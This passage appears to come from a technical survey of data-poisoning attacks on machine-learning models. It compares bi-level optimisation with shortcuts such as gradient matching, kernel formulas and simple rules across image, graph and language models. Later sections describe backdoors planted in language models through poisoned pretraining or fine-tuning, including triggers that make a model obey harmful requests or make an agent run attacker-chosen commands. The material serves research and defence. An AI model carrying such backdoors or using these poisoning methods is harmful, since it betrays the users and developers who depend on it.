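| CIFAR-10 | STL10 photographs | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10 | Face masks | 10% | 60% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | Satellite images | 0% | 20% | 50% |
| TinyImageNet | STL10 photographs | 0% | 40% | 70% |
| TinyImageNet | Face masks | 10% | 80% | 100% |
| TinyImageNet | Satellite images | 0% | 20% | 40% |

Liu and colleagues also measured the outer objective itself after training on CIFAR-10 with STL10 as the later task. The average similarity was 0.183 without poison, 0.257 with gradient matching, 0.463 with blending and 0.689 with PoisonedEncoder. PoisonedEncoder's fixed construction solved the bi-level problem better than gradient matching, which optimised its poison with access to a clean encoder and the contrastive loss. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because PoisonedEncoder puts the whole target into every poisoned image, while Geiping and colleagues designed gradient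 matching for slight edits. Liu and colleagues had no exact solution to compare with, so it is unclear how much better a poison could do.

A similar shortcut works for encoders trained on captioned images, because an attacker can give the target image a caption that names the wrong class.

### Minimising the victim's own loss

He, Zha and Katabi (2022), in *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning*, keep an iterative loop. Their attack, Contrastive Poisoning, is meant to make the encoder useless for any later task. The exact attack would maximise the loss of a head trained on the poisoned encoder. He and colleagues instead minimise the encoder's own training loss, over both its parameters and a small change $\delta_i$ to each image:

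$$\min_{\phi}\;\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;L_{\text{enc}}\big(\phi;\{x_i+\delta_i\}\big).$$

The limit $\epsilon$ allows each colour value to change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. As with unlearnable examples, the attacker and the victim minimise the same loss, so the attacker needs no hypergradient.

The noise gives the encoder an easy way to match two views of an image without learning what the image shows. After training on the poison, the encoder gave two views of a poisoned image almost the same representation, but its representations of two views of a clean image could be far apart. The researchers also differentiated through cropping and colour changes so that the noise would survive them.

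For noise specific to each image, the attack ran 600 rounds, each with 100 encoder steps and 100 noise updates. On CIFAR-10, the attack took 8 to 12 hours on four GPUs, while the victim's training took 8 to 10 hours. The whole attack therefore takes about as long as one training run, rather than needing a full run for every noise update.

The accuracy of a head on a newly trained SimCLR encoder fell from 91.8% to 44.9% on CIFAR-10, and from 69.3% to 48.2% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Noise from the original unlearnable-examples attack, which severely damages supervised networks, left SimCLR's accuracy at 91.3%. An attacker who replaces the outer objective with a training loss must therefore choose a loss close to the victim's.

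The noise's effect also depends on the contrastive method. MoCo and BYOL compare views using a second encoder whose parameters are a moving average of the first encoder's. Noise made for SimCLR left MoCo at 82.0% accuracy and BYOL at 85.4%. Using BYOL to make one noise pattern per class reduced all three methods to between 57% and 62%, but this requires labels.

In their MoCo experiments, He and colleagues also measured the effect of leaving out part of the derivative. Ordinary MoCo training sends no gradient through the second encoder. The victim's accuracy was 74.8% when they also left out this gradient while optimising the noise, and 55.1% when they differentiated through both encoders.

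The attack is weak unless the attacker can edit nearly all the data. With half of the images poisoned, SimCLR reached 83.7% accuracy, compared with 85.2% when it trained only on the clean half. The attack suits an owner who wants to make a published dataset useless for training, but not someone who can add only a few images to a web crawl.

### Simulating training to improve a trigger

*Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combines a similarity objective with simulated training. A network with parameters $\psi$ generates a faint trigger for each image, and the poison consists of reference images with triggers added. The attacker chooses $\psi$ to maximise $S$, the average similarity, under an encoder trained on the poison, between clean reference images and other images with triggers added.

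The trigger affects this objective in two ways, because it appears both in the training data and in the images the attacker will later submit. The full derivative is

$$\frac{dS}{d\psi}=\frac{\partial S}{\partial\psi}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial\phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\psi}.$$

The first term is the effect of changing the trigger while the encoder stays fixed, and the second is the effect of changing the encoder through its training data. Sun and colleagues keep only the first term, which avoids computing an inverse Hessian or backpropagating through training. This shortcut would fail in an ordinary poisoning attack because the first term is zero there.

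They still simulate the training. They train a surrogate encoder for several steps on the current poison, update the trigger generator against that encoder, and repeat. They occasionally restart the surrogate from new parameters so that the trigger does not depend on one training run. To see which parts mattered, they removed each in turn and measured the success rate on CIFAR-10 with 1% poison. The attacker's surrogate used SimSiam, another method that trains encoders without labels.

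| Victim's method | Complete attack | No simulated training | No trigger optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 91.27% | 71.98% | 12.84% |
| BYOL | 97.17% | 60.13% | 11.97% |
| SimSiam | 84.63% | 17.44% | 12.01% |

Leaving out the simulated training reduced success by 19 to 67 percentage points, which is strong evidence that updating the surrogate helps. The experiment did not restore the missing second term of the derivative, so it doesn't show how much that approximation loses.

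CTRL, an attack with a fixed trigger, succeeded in only 24% to 35% of cases in the main CIFAR-10 tests. The researchers argue that contrastive training weakens fixed triggers because it pushes different images apart, including poisoned images that share a trigger. Distortions can also remove the trigger. On the 100-class ImageNet subset, CTRL's success rate fell from 35.62% to 1.04% when blur was added to the victim's training, while the optimised trigger still worked 99.13% of the time.

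Sources disagree about whether fixed triggers are weak. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) describes CTRL as comparable to backdoor attacks on supervised models. Sun and colleagues attribute their lower figures to the victim's training. Their encoders reached about 90% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, while those in the original CTRL experiments reached 80.2%. The advantage of optimisation may therefore depend partly on how well the victim trains the encoder.

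Optimisation may also matter more when the trigger has to be faint. Liu and colleagues adapted PoisonedEncoder to backdoors by combining reference images with images with a random patch. Without optimising anything, they made heads misclassify 96.54% of images containing the patch. The patch covered about a tenth of each image, whereas Sun and colleagues could change each colour value only slightly.

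*Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) attributes significant gains in both attack success and stealth to bi-level trigger optimisation. These gains support the use of simulated training to design triggers. The paper also describes the underlying weakness as common to several types of data, including graphs and combinations of images and text, but this does not show that the same approximation will be equally accurate for every type of encoder.

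### Making representations reveal group membership

Fair representation learning trains an encoder to keep information about a sensitive attribute $a$, such as gender, out of its representations $z$. A bank could then train heads on these representations for many credit decisions, including ones it has not yet planned, without the heads learning to use that attribute. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Poisoning Fair Representations*, poison the encoder's training data so that the representations contain information about the attribute.

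Their ideal objective is the mutual information $I(a;z)$, which measures how much a representation reveals about the attribute and is zero when it reveals nothing. No head can extract more information about $a$ than $z$ contains, so the attacker does not need to choose a head. But mutual information has no usable formula for the output of a deep encoder. The researchers therefore start from a lower limit,

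$$I(a;z)\ge\mathbb E\big[\log q(a\mid z)\big]+H(a),$$

where $q$ is the best available classifier for predicting $a$ from $z$, and $H(a)$ is the uncertainty about $a$ before seeing $z$.

Using this limit directly would require training a new classifier whenever the representations changed. To avoid this third level, Liu, Wang and colleagues measure how far apart the two groups are, relative to the spread within each group:

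$$s=(\mu_0-\mu_1)^\top(S_0+S_1+cI)^{-1}(\mu_0-\mu_1).$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the groups' average representations, $S_0$ and $S_1$ are their covariance matrices, and $c$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. This is Fisher's linear discriminant score. If the representation is one number with variance 1 in both groups, the score is about $4/2=2$ when the averages are 2 apart and about $16/2=8$ when they are 4 apart.

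The score can miss nonlinear information. Suppose everyone in one group has a representation near 0, while half of the other group is near −3 and half near 3. The two groups have the same average, so the score is zero, even though the representation determines the group. The researchers report that the score closely tracked the loss of a logistic regression that predicted the group. But logistic regression is also linear, so this comparison could not reveal the problem.

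The attack replaces the encoder's training with gradient matching at a fixed, pretrained encoder, using $-s$ as the goal's loss. It doesn't change the labels or the sensitive attribute, and a penalty on the edits confines most changes to fewer features.

### How much poison the approximation needs

Liu, Wang and colleagues also derive a condition on the number of poisoned examples, $P$, in a training set of size $N$. The batch size is $n$, the learning rate is $\alpha$, $g_a$ is the gradient of $-s$, and $C$ limits how fast the gradients can change. In their proof, they assume that each poisoned example's gradient equals $g_a$ on average, and that the clean gradients are random noise with mean zero and size $\sigma$.

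The average gradient of a batch is then $(P/N)g_a$, so a training step improves the attacker's objective by about $\alpha(P/N)\|g_a\|^2$. Curvature and noise can undo at most $\frac{\alpha^2C}{2}(\|g_a\|^2+\sigma^2/n)$ of this. The attack is therefore certain to make progress on average if

$$\frac PN\ge c_0+\frac{\alpha C}{2}+\frac{\alpha C\sigma^2}{2n\|g_a\|^2},$$

where $c_0$ is a small constant such as 0.0001. For example, let $\alpha C=0.01$ and $\sigma^2/\|g_a\|^2=100$. With batches of 512 examples, the condition requires about 0.6% poison. With batches of 64, it requires about 1.3%, because smaller batches average out less of the noise.

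The paper calls this the minimum amount of poison, but the proof only shows that this amount is sufficient. A smaller amount might also work, especially since the proof allows for curvature as if the whole batch were poisoned. The condition also covers only one step from a well-trained model. Once the poison has moved the model, the clean gradients no longer average to zero and begin to pull it back.

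The experiments tested four fair-representation models on two datasets of personal records. The sensitive attribute was gender in the first, which had 48,842 census records, and age in the second, which had 1,000 credit records. Poisoning 5% to 15% of the training data made the sensitive attribute easier to predict. The effect was usually larger than that of four versions of an existing attack, which copies selected records and flips their labels or sensitive attributes. The accuracy of heads trained for the intended task changed little. Against one model, the penalty on edits reduced their total size by a third without weakening the attack. Smaller batches weakened the attack against three of the four models, as expected from the formula.

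These tests favoured the attacker. The victims were small networks already trained on the clean data, which then trained on the poison for only 20 or 50 more epochs. The researchers also used the same starting parameters and did not reshuffle the examples between epochs. The results are evidence that gradient matching works when an existing encoder is trained further, but weaker evidence that it works when one is trained from scratch.

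### Estimating the effect of one edge

Some encoders learn a vector, called a node embedding, for each node in a graph, such as each paper in a citation network. DeepWalk takes random walks along the edges and gives similar embeddings to nodes that appear close together on the walks. An attacker can poison the embeddings by adding or removing edges, but cannot differentiate through the random choice of walks.

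Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, replace the training with a matrix calculation. They use an earlier result that, under certain assumptions, DeepWalk is equivalent to factorising a matrix computed from the graph. If each embedding has $K$ numbers, the best factorisation keeps the matrix's $K$ largest singular values, which measure the strength of its main patterns. The loss that remains after training is

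$$L=\sqrt{\sum_{p>K}\sigma_p^2},$$

where the $\sigma_p$ are the singular values in decreasing order. The attacker can therefore calculate the loss without sampling walks or training embeddings, and the bi-level problem becomes a single-level one.

Recomputing the singular values for every possible edge would still take too long on a large graph. Bojchevski and Günnemann avoid this with a first-order estimate. Let $A$ be the adjacency matrix, with a 1 for every pair of connected nodes, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of each node's number of connections. They start from the solutions of $Au=\lambda Du$, where $\lambda$ is an eigenvalue and $u$ its eigenvector, scaled so that $u^\top Du=1$. Changing the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ changes $\lambda$ by approximately

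$$\Delta\lambda=w\big(2u_iu_j-\lambda(u_i^2+u_j^2)\big),$$

with $w=1$ for an added edge and $w=-1$ for a removed one. The first term comes from the change in $A$, and the second from the extra or missing connection at each node.

In a graph of four nodes connected in a square, the eigenvalue −1 has the eigenvector $(1,-1,1,-1)/\sqrt8$, so $u_1u_3=\frac18$ and $u_1^2+u_3^2=\frac28$. If we add an edge between opposite corners 1 and 3, the formula gives $\Delta\lambda=\frac28+\frac28=0.5$, so the estimated new eigenvalue is −0.5. Solving the equation again with the added edge gives −0.667. The table shows all four eigenvalues.

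| Before | Estimate after adding the edge | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.333 |
| −1 | −0.5 | −0.667 |

To estimate the loss from the eigenvalues, the researchers use an upper bound on each singular value and omit a logarithm in DeepWalk's matrix. With one-step walks and one number per node, the estimated loss in this example falls from 4 to 3.54. Recomputing the singular values, still without the logarithm, gives 3.03. The estimate is too high but correctly shows that the loss falls, so an attacker who wants to increase the loss would reject this edge.

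In a large graph, one edge makes much less difference. Bojchevski and Günnemann found that the errors in the estimated eigenvalues were several orders of magnitude smaller than the eigenvalues. They also compared estimated and actual losses for 20,000 possible changes to Cora, a citation network of 2,810 papers. The correlation was 0.90, so the estimate ranked the edges well. Most of the remaining error probably comes from the upper limits and the missing logarithm.

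A more direct gradient method had a correlation of only 0.11. It differentiates the loss as if edges could change by tiny amounts, but an attacker can only add or remove a whole edge. The eigenvalue formula is also a first-order approximation, but it applies to the matrices $A$ and $D$, where adding or removing one edge changes only a few entries.

The calculation took a few seconds on the graphs tested. The attack scored a sample of possible edges once and chose those with the highest estimated loss. Periodically recomputing the exact eigenvalues did not help, which supports a one-shot approximation in this case.

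The researchers then retrained DeepWalk on the altered graphs and used the new embeddings to classify the nodes. On Cora, removing 500 edges, or 6.3%, lowered the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, by 4.71% for the version of DeepWalk that samples random walks. Removing the same number of central edges lowered it by 1.22%. In a network of political blogs, adding 6% more edges reduced classification performance by more than 23%.

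To make a head misclassify one chosen node, the attacker also has to predict how the head will respond. Bojchevski and Günnemann trained ten heads on the clean embeddings and kept them fixed while scoring the edges. They allowed three more changes than the node had connections. On average, the heads misclassified 77.89% of nodes after these changes, compared with 33.64% after random changes. They left the full three-level problem for future work, so the effect of keeping the heads fixed is unknown.

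## The case for closed formulas and for no optimisation at all

Bojchevski and Günnemann could skip DeepWalk's training because a matrix calculation gives nearly the same result. Other researchers have looked for a similar shortcut for neural networks. If a simple model with a closed-form solution behaves enough like the victim model, the attacker can differentiate that solution instead of a training run. A more radical view is that the attacker often doesn't need to optimise anything, because poison chosen by a simple rule, or written to demonstrate the behaviour the attacker wants, works without it.

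### Neural tangent kernels

In *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, Yuan and Wu (2021) tried to make a dataset useless for training any network. As with unlearnable examples, their attack slightly edits every image and leaves the labels unchanged. But it keeps the original bi-level objective, the trained model's loss on clean validation images.

They replace the victim with an infinitely wide network. In a very wide network, training can fit the data by moving each parameter only slightly, so the output stays close to a linear function of the parameters. Gradient descent on a linear model with squared loss has an explicit solution. This solution depends on the network only through the neural tangent kernel,

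$$k(x,x')=\nabla_\theta F(x,\theta)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta F(x',\theta),$$

which is large when a training step on $x'$ strongly changes the output for $x$. In a network of ordinary width, the kernel depends on the random starting parameters and changes during training. In the infinite-width limit it does neither.

Let $K_D$ be the $n\times n$ table of kernel values between the $n$ training examples, $K_V$ the table of values between validation and training examples, and $Y$ the training labels. With learning rate $\eta$ and training time $t$, the outputs $u$ on the training examples follow $\frac{du}{dt}=-\eta K_D(u-Y)$. Solving this equation gives the average prediction on the validation inputs, taken over all random starts:

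$$\bar F_t(V)=K_V\,K_D^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\eta K_Dt}\big)\,Y.$$

Edits to the training images change $K_V$ and $K_D$, so the attacker can differentiate the validation loss with respect to every pixel without running any training steps.

For example, suppose a validation image with the correct label 1 has a kernel value of 0.9 with a training image labelled 1, and 0.3 with a training image labelled −1. Each training image has a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0 with the other. A fully trained network predicts $0.9-0.3=0.6$ for the validation image. If edits to the training images change the first two values to 0.5 and 0.6, the prediction becomes −0.1 and the validation image gets the wrong label. Either edit alone would have left the prediction positive.

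The factor in brackets accounts for unfinished training, which implicit differentiation ignores. Along an eigenvector of $K_D$ with eigenvalue $\kappa$, the network has fitted a fraction $1-e^{-\eta\kappa t}$ of the labels' component. With $\eta t=10$, this fraction is over 99.99% for $\kappa=1$ but under 10% for $\kappa=0.01$.

The choice of training time made a large difference in the CIFAR-10 experiments. The formula described a five-layer network trained with squared loss, while one of the victims was a ResNet-18 trained with the usual classification loss and random distortions. Edits of at most 8 per colour value reduced the ResNet-18's accuracy from 91.9% to 33.3% when the attacker chose a short training time. Edits computed for infinitely long training, which the standard bi-level problem assumes, reduced it only to 81.5%. Yuan and Wu point out that real victims train for far less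 time. The best training time differed between victims, so an attacker who doesn't know the victim has to guess it. However, every finite time Yuan and Wu tried reduced the ResNet-18's accuracy to 52.5% or lower.

### The cost in training examples

The computation grows with the number of training examples, $n$, instead of the number of parameters. The attacker must differentiate through the inverse and the exponential of an $n\times n$ matrix, and inverting a matrix by standard methods takes about eight times as long when $n$ doubles. For the 42,500 CIFAR-10 images in the experiment, the matrix has 1.8 billion entries and needs about 7 gigabytes. For the 1.3 million images of ImageNet, it would need almost 7 terabytes.

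Yuan and Wu therefore divided the dataset into blocks and optimised each block separately. This keeps the matrices small, but edits in different blocks can no longer reinforce each other. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on the resulting dataset.

| Images per block | Accuracy after poisoning | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.8% | 5.8 seconds |
| 100 | 80.3% | 16.8 seconds |
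| 1,000 | 49.6% | 3.5 minutes |
| 4,000 | 39.7% | 34 minutes |

The times appear to be for one block, since poisoning all of CIFAR-10 in blocks of 4,000 took five hours. Deep Confuse, an earlier attack that trains a network to generate the edits, took five to seven days.

### How well the kernel predicts a real network

The formula assumes a kernel that never changes, so it leaves out the way ordinary networks learn new representations. Hayase and Oh (2022), in *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels*, measured how much this matters for a backdoor. They trained a network of ordinary width once on clean data, computed the kernel at its trained parameters, and used the formula to optimise a few poisoned images. They then trained the network on the poisoned data. The task was to tell trucks from deer in CIFAR-10. The success rate is the share of test images with the trigger that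 the network gave the attacker's label.

| Poisoned images | Success predicted by the kernel | Success on the real network | Ordinary poison on the real network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.2% | 11.0% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 35.2% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 95.2% | 72.1% | 21.3% |
| 30 | 96.4% | 90.7% | 49.6% |

The ordinary poison was made by adding the trigger to random images and changing their labels. It took 100 of these images to reach 79.1%, so optimisation reduced the number needed almost tenfold. The kernel's predictions greatly overestimated the attack's success at the smallest budgets, and an attacker who relied on them would have expected one image to be enough.

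The infinite-width kernel did much worse. Ten images optimised against it succeeded in 23.1% of cases, hardly better than ordinary poison. With a kernel computed at random starting parameters, the success rate was 11.3%. The approximation was therefore useful only when it included what the network had learned from the clean data. Yuan and Wu's attack may have tolerated a less accurate approximation because it edits every training image, so even roughly correct edits can add up to a large effect.

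The formula also gives the effect of a single poisoned example exactly, as long as the kernel stays fixed. Write $r(x,x')$ for the part of the kernel value that the clean training data do not already account for. Adding a poisoned example $x_p$ with label $y_p$ changes the fully trained prediction for an input $x_a$ by

$$\frac{r(x_a,x_p)}{r(x_p,x_p)}\,\big(y_p-F(x_p)\big),$$

where $F$ is the clean model. Suppose the clean data determine one feature, and only the trigger affects a second. If the clean model predicts −1 for an image with any trigger, and the poison has label 1, the last factor is 2. With a trigger of strength 0.2 in both the poison and the test image, the prediction rises by 2, from −1 to 1. With a trigger of strength 0.8 in the poison, it rises by only 0.5, because the model can fit the poison with a smaller weight on that feature. Hayase and Oh found the same pattern in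 their optimised images, whose triggers became fainter as the number of images fell.

They chose a kernel partly because they thought gradients through a whole training run were too slow to compute and too noisy to use. Engstrom and colleagues have since made these gradients usable on CIFAR-10 by smoothing the training procedure, but nobody has compared the two approaches on the same attack.

### Ranking text with a word-count model

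Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, used an even simpler substitute on language models with up to 11 billion parameters. Developers tune such models on many tasks written as instructions, often with examples from outside contributors. The attacker wanted the tuned model to classify any text containing a chosen phrase as positive, even in tasks with no poisoned examples.

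A bag-of-words model ignores word order and adds up a weight for each word or short phrase. If the attacker's phrase appears $c$ times in an example labelled positive, and the model gives that label probability $p$, a gradient step raises the phrase's weight in proportion to $c(1-p)$. The examples most useful to the attacker therefore repeat the phrase and have a low $p$. Wan and colleagues combined these two properties into a score, taking $p$ from another language model, and selected existing texts with high scores without computing any gradients.

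They compared the ranking with random choice, using 100 examples with wrong labels. On sentiment tasks that the model had not seen in training, random examples were more effective, making the model misread 83.8% of negative texts as positive, compared with 69.2% for ranked examples. On toxicity tasks, the ranked examples were more effective, at 70.7% compared with 37.7%. Averaged over the test datasets, four for sentiment and nine for toxicity and similar tasks, the rates are about 70% for the ranking and 52% for random choice.

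The ranking therefore helped the poison spread to other tasks, but it did not reliably identify the strongest example for any particular task. A linear model gives each phrase one weight, whereas a language model can learn that the phrase is positive in film reviews and not in abusive comments.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, give another reason to distrust scores for single examples. They found that fine-tuning on a small set of poisoned examples may fail to create a backdoor, while the same examples create a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The model learns from the clean examples that the trigger distinguishes the poison. Neither a ranking that scores each text separately nor an influence estimate that adds up separate effects can capture this interaction between examples.

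### Linear classifiers without the bi-level problem

*The Hammer and the Nut* (Cinà, Biggio and colleagues, 2021) asks whether an attacker needs bi-level optimisation when the victim model is linear. For indiscriminate attacks, it compares a simple rule with the support vector machine attack by Biggio and colleagues and a later version for logistic regression, both of which retrain the classifier as a poisoned point moves.

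Their rule instead puts the poison where one class is most common and gives it another class's label, so that no straight boundary can separate the classes. To find such a place, the attacker maximises

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\exp\left(-\frac{\|x_p-x_i\|^2}{h}\right),$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_m$ are clean examples of the class and $h$ is their average distance from each other. If the examples are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 9, then $h$ is about 4.2. The score is 0.64 at 2 and 0.25 at 9, so the rule chooses a typical value and avoids the outlier. The search involves no classifier and no access to the victim's training set, only similar data.

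Cinà and colleagues reduced the computation further by building each poisoned image as a weighted combination of existing ones. They optimised 15 weights instead of 784 pixel values for MNIST, and 30 weights instead of 3,072 colour values for CIFAR-10. The next table gives the time needed to make 100 poisoned images for MNIST and 75 for CIFAR-10, in each case 20% of the final training set.

| Data and victim | Density rule | Bi-level method |
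|---|---|---|
| MNIST, support vector machine | About 11 seconds | 123 to 168 seconds |
| MNIST, logistic regression | About 11 seconds | 261 to 460 seconds |
| CIFAR-10, support vector machine | 6 to 7 seconds | 40 to 116 seconds |
| CIFAR-10, logistic regression | 7 to 9 seconds | 1.8 to 4.9 hours |

They describe the damage to accuracy as comparable to that of the bi-level attacks, or greater when the victim used a weak penalty on large parameters. This is surprising because, in their two-dimensional illustration, the bi-level objective is highest far from the location given by the rule. One explanation is that the bi-level objective is a loss, which can rise while accuracy hardly drops any further, as in Moreira Costa and colleagues' spam-filter attacks.

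The experiments were small, with 400 clean training images for MNIST and 300 for CIFAR-10, and the attacker could add a lot of mislabelled poison. The speed advantage also depends on which bi-level method is used for comparison. Moreira Costa and colleagues' local solver took less than a second on most of their datasets, though these had far fewer features. So a simple rule can replace the bi-level attacks available in 2021 against small linear classifiers, but the experiments do not show how close either method came to the best possible attack. Cinà and colleagues left non-linear classifiers for later work.

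### Noise that marks the class

Simple rules also work against deep networks when the attack edits the entire training set. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, 2021) found that the edits made by several optimised attacks were almost linearly separable by class, so a linear model could predict an image's label from the noise alone. That would explain why networks rely on the noise instead of the pictures.

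To test this explanation, Yu generated artificial noise with the same property and found it as powerful as the optimised attacks. Generating it for ImageNet took seconds instead of dozens of hours. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) applies the idea by constructing the noise with only linear classifiers.

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Hapuarachchi and Xiong, 2026) compared several of these attacks by training a pretrained ResNet-50 on poisoned CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell to 55.3% with Yuan and Wu's kernel-based edits, 47.3% with Yu's artificial noise, and 40.2% with Deep Confuse, which Yuan and Wu had found weaker than their own attack against unfamiliar networks. The ranking of these attacks evidently depends on the victim, but optimising against a kernel gave no advantage here over noise made without any model.

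Linear separability does not explain every such attack. A logistic regression fitted 99.8% of the labels on the kernel-based images, compared with 48.0% on clean ones. On images with autoregressive noise, in which each pixel's change depends on its neighbours' changes, the regression fitted 48.8%, yet the ResNet-50 trained on them reached only 58.0% accuracy.

A victim can also remove the shortcut through adversarial training, which means training on images with small worst-case changes. This restored accuracy to 83.4% for the kernel-based attack and 85.8% for the artificial noise, compared with about 85% for clean data. Changing one pixel to identify the class was much harder to undo, and a VGG19 network reached only 12.2% accuracy after adversarial training.

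### A near-constant number of documents

The simplest way to poison language-model pre-training, where repeated training runs take the most computation, is to insert documents that demonstrate the behaviour the attacker wants. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in 2025 in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and twice as much text.

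The training data for each model contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, inserted at random positions. Every combination of settings was repeated with three random seeds, which made 72 models. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. The poisoned documents contained random tokens as examples of gibberish and were not optimised against a surrogate model.

The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output, which measures how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack did not succeed with 100 documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size.

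The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. This was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model but 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. If the attack had required the same share at every size, it would have needed about 5,400 documents for the largest model.

A plausible explanation is that the trigger almost never appears in clean text, so more clean documents do little to teach the model a different response to it. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution.

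The same pattern appeared when they taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests only after a trigger. In the fine-tuning, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on success. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters and also finds that the number of poisoned examples matters, not their share. In those runs, having at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones also kept 31 of the 36 successful backdoors almost entirely inactive without the trigger.

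The arrangement of the poisoned examples can still matter. In the language-switching experiments, a model needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model must take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data, a requirement that gradient matching at a fixed model cannot represent.

### Where simple insertion may fall short

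Documents that demonstrate a behaviour also reveal it to anyone who searches the training data. A content filter can look for gibberish or for the forbidden answers in a fine-tuning attack, but this does not establish whether poison survives the filters developers apply to web data. Direct insertion remains a strong baseline when the inserted examples are not removed. In Rosser and colleagues' *Infusion* experiments, mislabelled copies of the target beat the influence-based edits.

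Optimising the poison does not necessarily hide it. Wan and colleagues' ranking selects texts whose labels have low probability under a model, so their training loss tends to be high. Removing the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss removed half of the poison. After retraining, the attack's success rate was 35.2%, compared with more than 90% in the corresponding unfiltered experiment, and ordinary accuracy fell by 3 percentage points. The filter worked well only when the researchers measured loss after two epochs. After six, the model had learned the poisoned examples too, and removing half of them would have required removing 53.2% of the data.

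Producing gibberish is also an easy behaviour to teach. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the 250-document result does not show that the same number could install a complex policy for stealing data, especially in a much larger model. Souly and colleagues left open whether harder behaviours need more poisoned documents, and whether a backdoor from pre-training survives the later training that turns the model into an assistant.

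In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then trained them further on clean data to act as agents that carry out tasks on a computer. Poisoning 0.1% of the pre-training text could make the finished agent run commands chosen by the attacker. With the more effective of two types of trigger, at least one of 32 attempts succeeded for 92.7% of prompts on the largest model and 13.1% on the smallest. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, 92.7% would correspond to a success rate of about 8% per attempt.

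That poison amounted to about 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times as many as in the 250 gibberish documents. The attack still succeeded occasionally on the largest model with 0.0005% poison, or about 500,000 tokens. So a complex backdoor is possible without bi-level optimisation, but it may take far more text to make it work often. Two styles of poison that conveyed the same behaviour in different ways also had substantially different success rates in most configurations.

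Neither study tried an indiscriminate attack on a language model, which would aim to lower its overall accuracy. In such an attack, the clean data directly counteract the poison because they contain many examples of the correct behaviour. For indiscriminate attacks on image classifiers, Lu and colleagues used 3% poison and Cinà and colleagues used 20%. The near-constant number of documents needed for a backdoor is no reason to expect the same for an indiscriminate attack.

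The main experiments by Souly and colleagues did not compare optimised with unoptimised poison. They show that optimisation is unnecessary once the attacker can insert 250 documents, but not how many an optimised attack would need. Hayase and Oh's results suggest that it could need far fewer, since ten optimised images did almost as well as 100 ordinary ones, though on a two-class image task with a much smaller network. Researchers could test this on language models by optimising a set of 100 documents, the number that failed without optimisation, and training the same models on it.

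## Whether the estimates hold after retraining, on other models and after filtering

Testing poisons by retraining takes a full training run for each one, and one-shot methods exist to avoid those runs. They are useful only if their estimates predict how a newly trained model will behave. The poison must also work on models the attacker has never seen, and it must survive filtering to reach the training data.

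### What influence functions estimate in a deep network

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that influence functions perform poorly in practice in their original form. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, investigated why. They compared the estimated effect of deleting one training example with the effect of retraining without it, and divided the difference into five parts:

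1. Retraining starts from the initial parameters, while the estimate describes a small movement away from the trained ones.
2. Damping keeps the estimated parameters close to their old values.
3. Most networks stop training before they reach a minimum, so further training would change them even if nobody deleted anything.
4. The estimate is linear.
5. The software only approximates the product with the inverse Hessian.

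The first part, the difference between continuing training and starting a new run, can be large even when the others are zero. Take two parameters and two training examples with losses $\frac12(\theta_1+\theta_2-2)^2$ and $\frac12(\theta_1-\theta_2)^2$. Training on both gives $(1,1)$, where both losses and both gradients are zero. The influence function therefore predicts that deleting the second example changes nothing, which is correct if training continues from $(1,1)$. But a new run that starts from $(0,2)$ without the second example stays there, because the first loss is already zero at that point. The Hessian in this example is the identity matrix, so neither damping nor numerical error causes the failure.

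Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random examples, one at a time, from each network's training data. The table gives the correlation between the estimated and actual changes in test loss on MNIST. The last column instead compares the estimates with the proximal Bregman response, the local response that Grosse and colleagues later used as their test for language models.

| Network | Retrained from the initial parameters | Training continued from the trained parameters | Held near its trained state |
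|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

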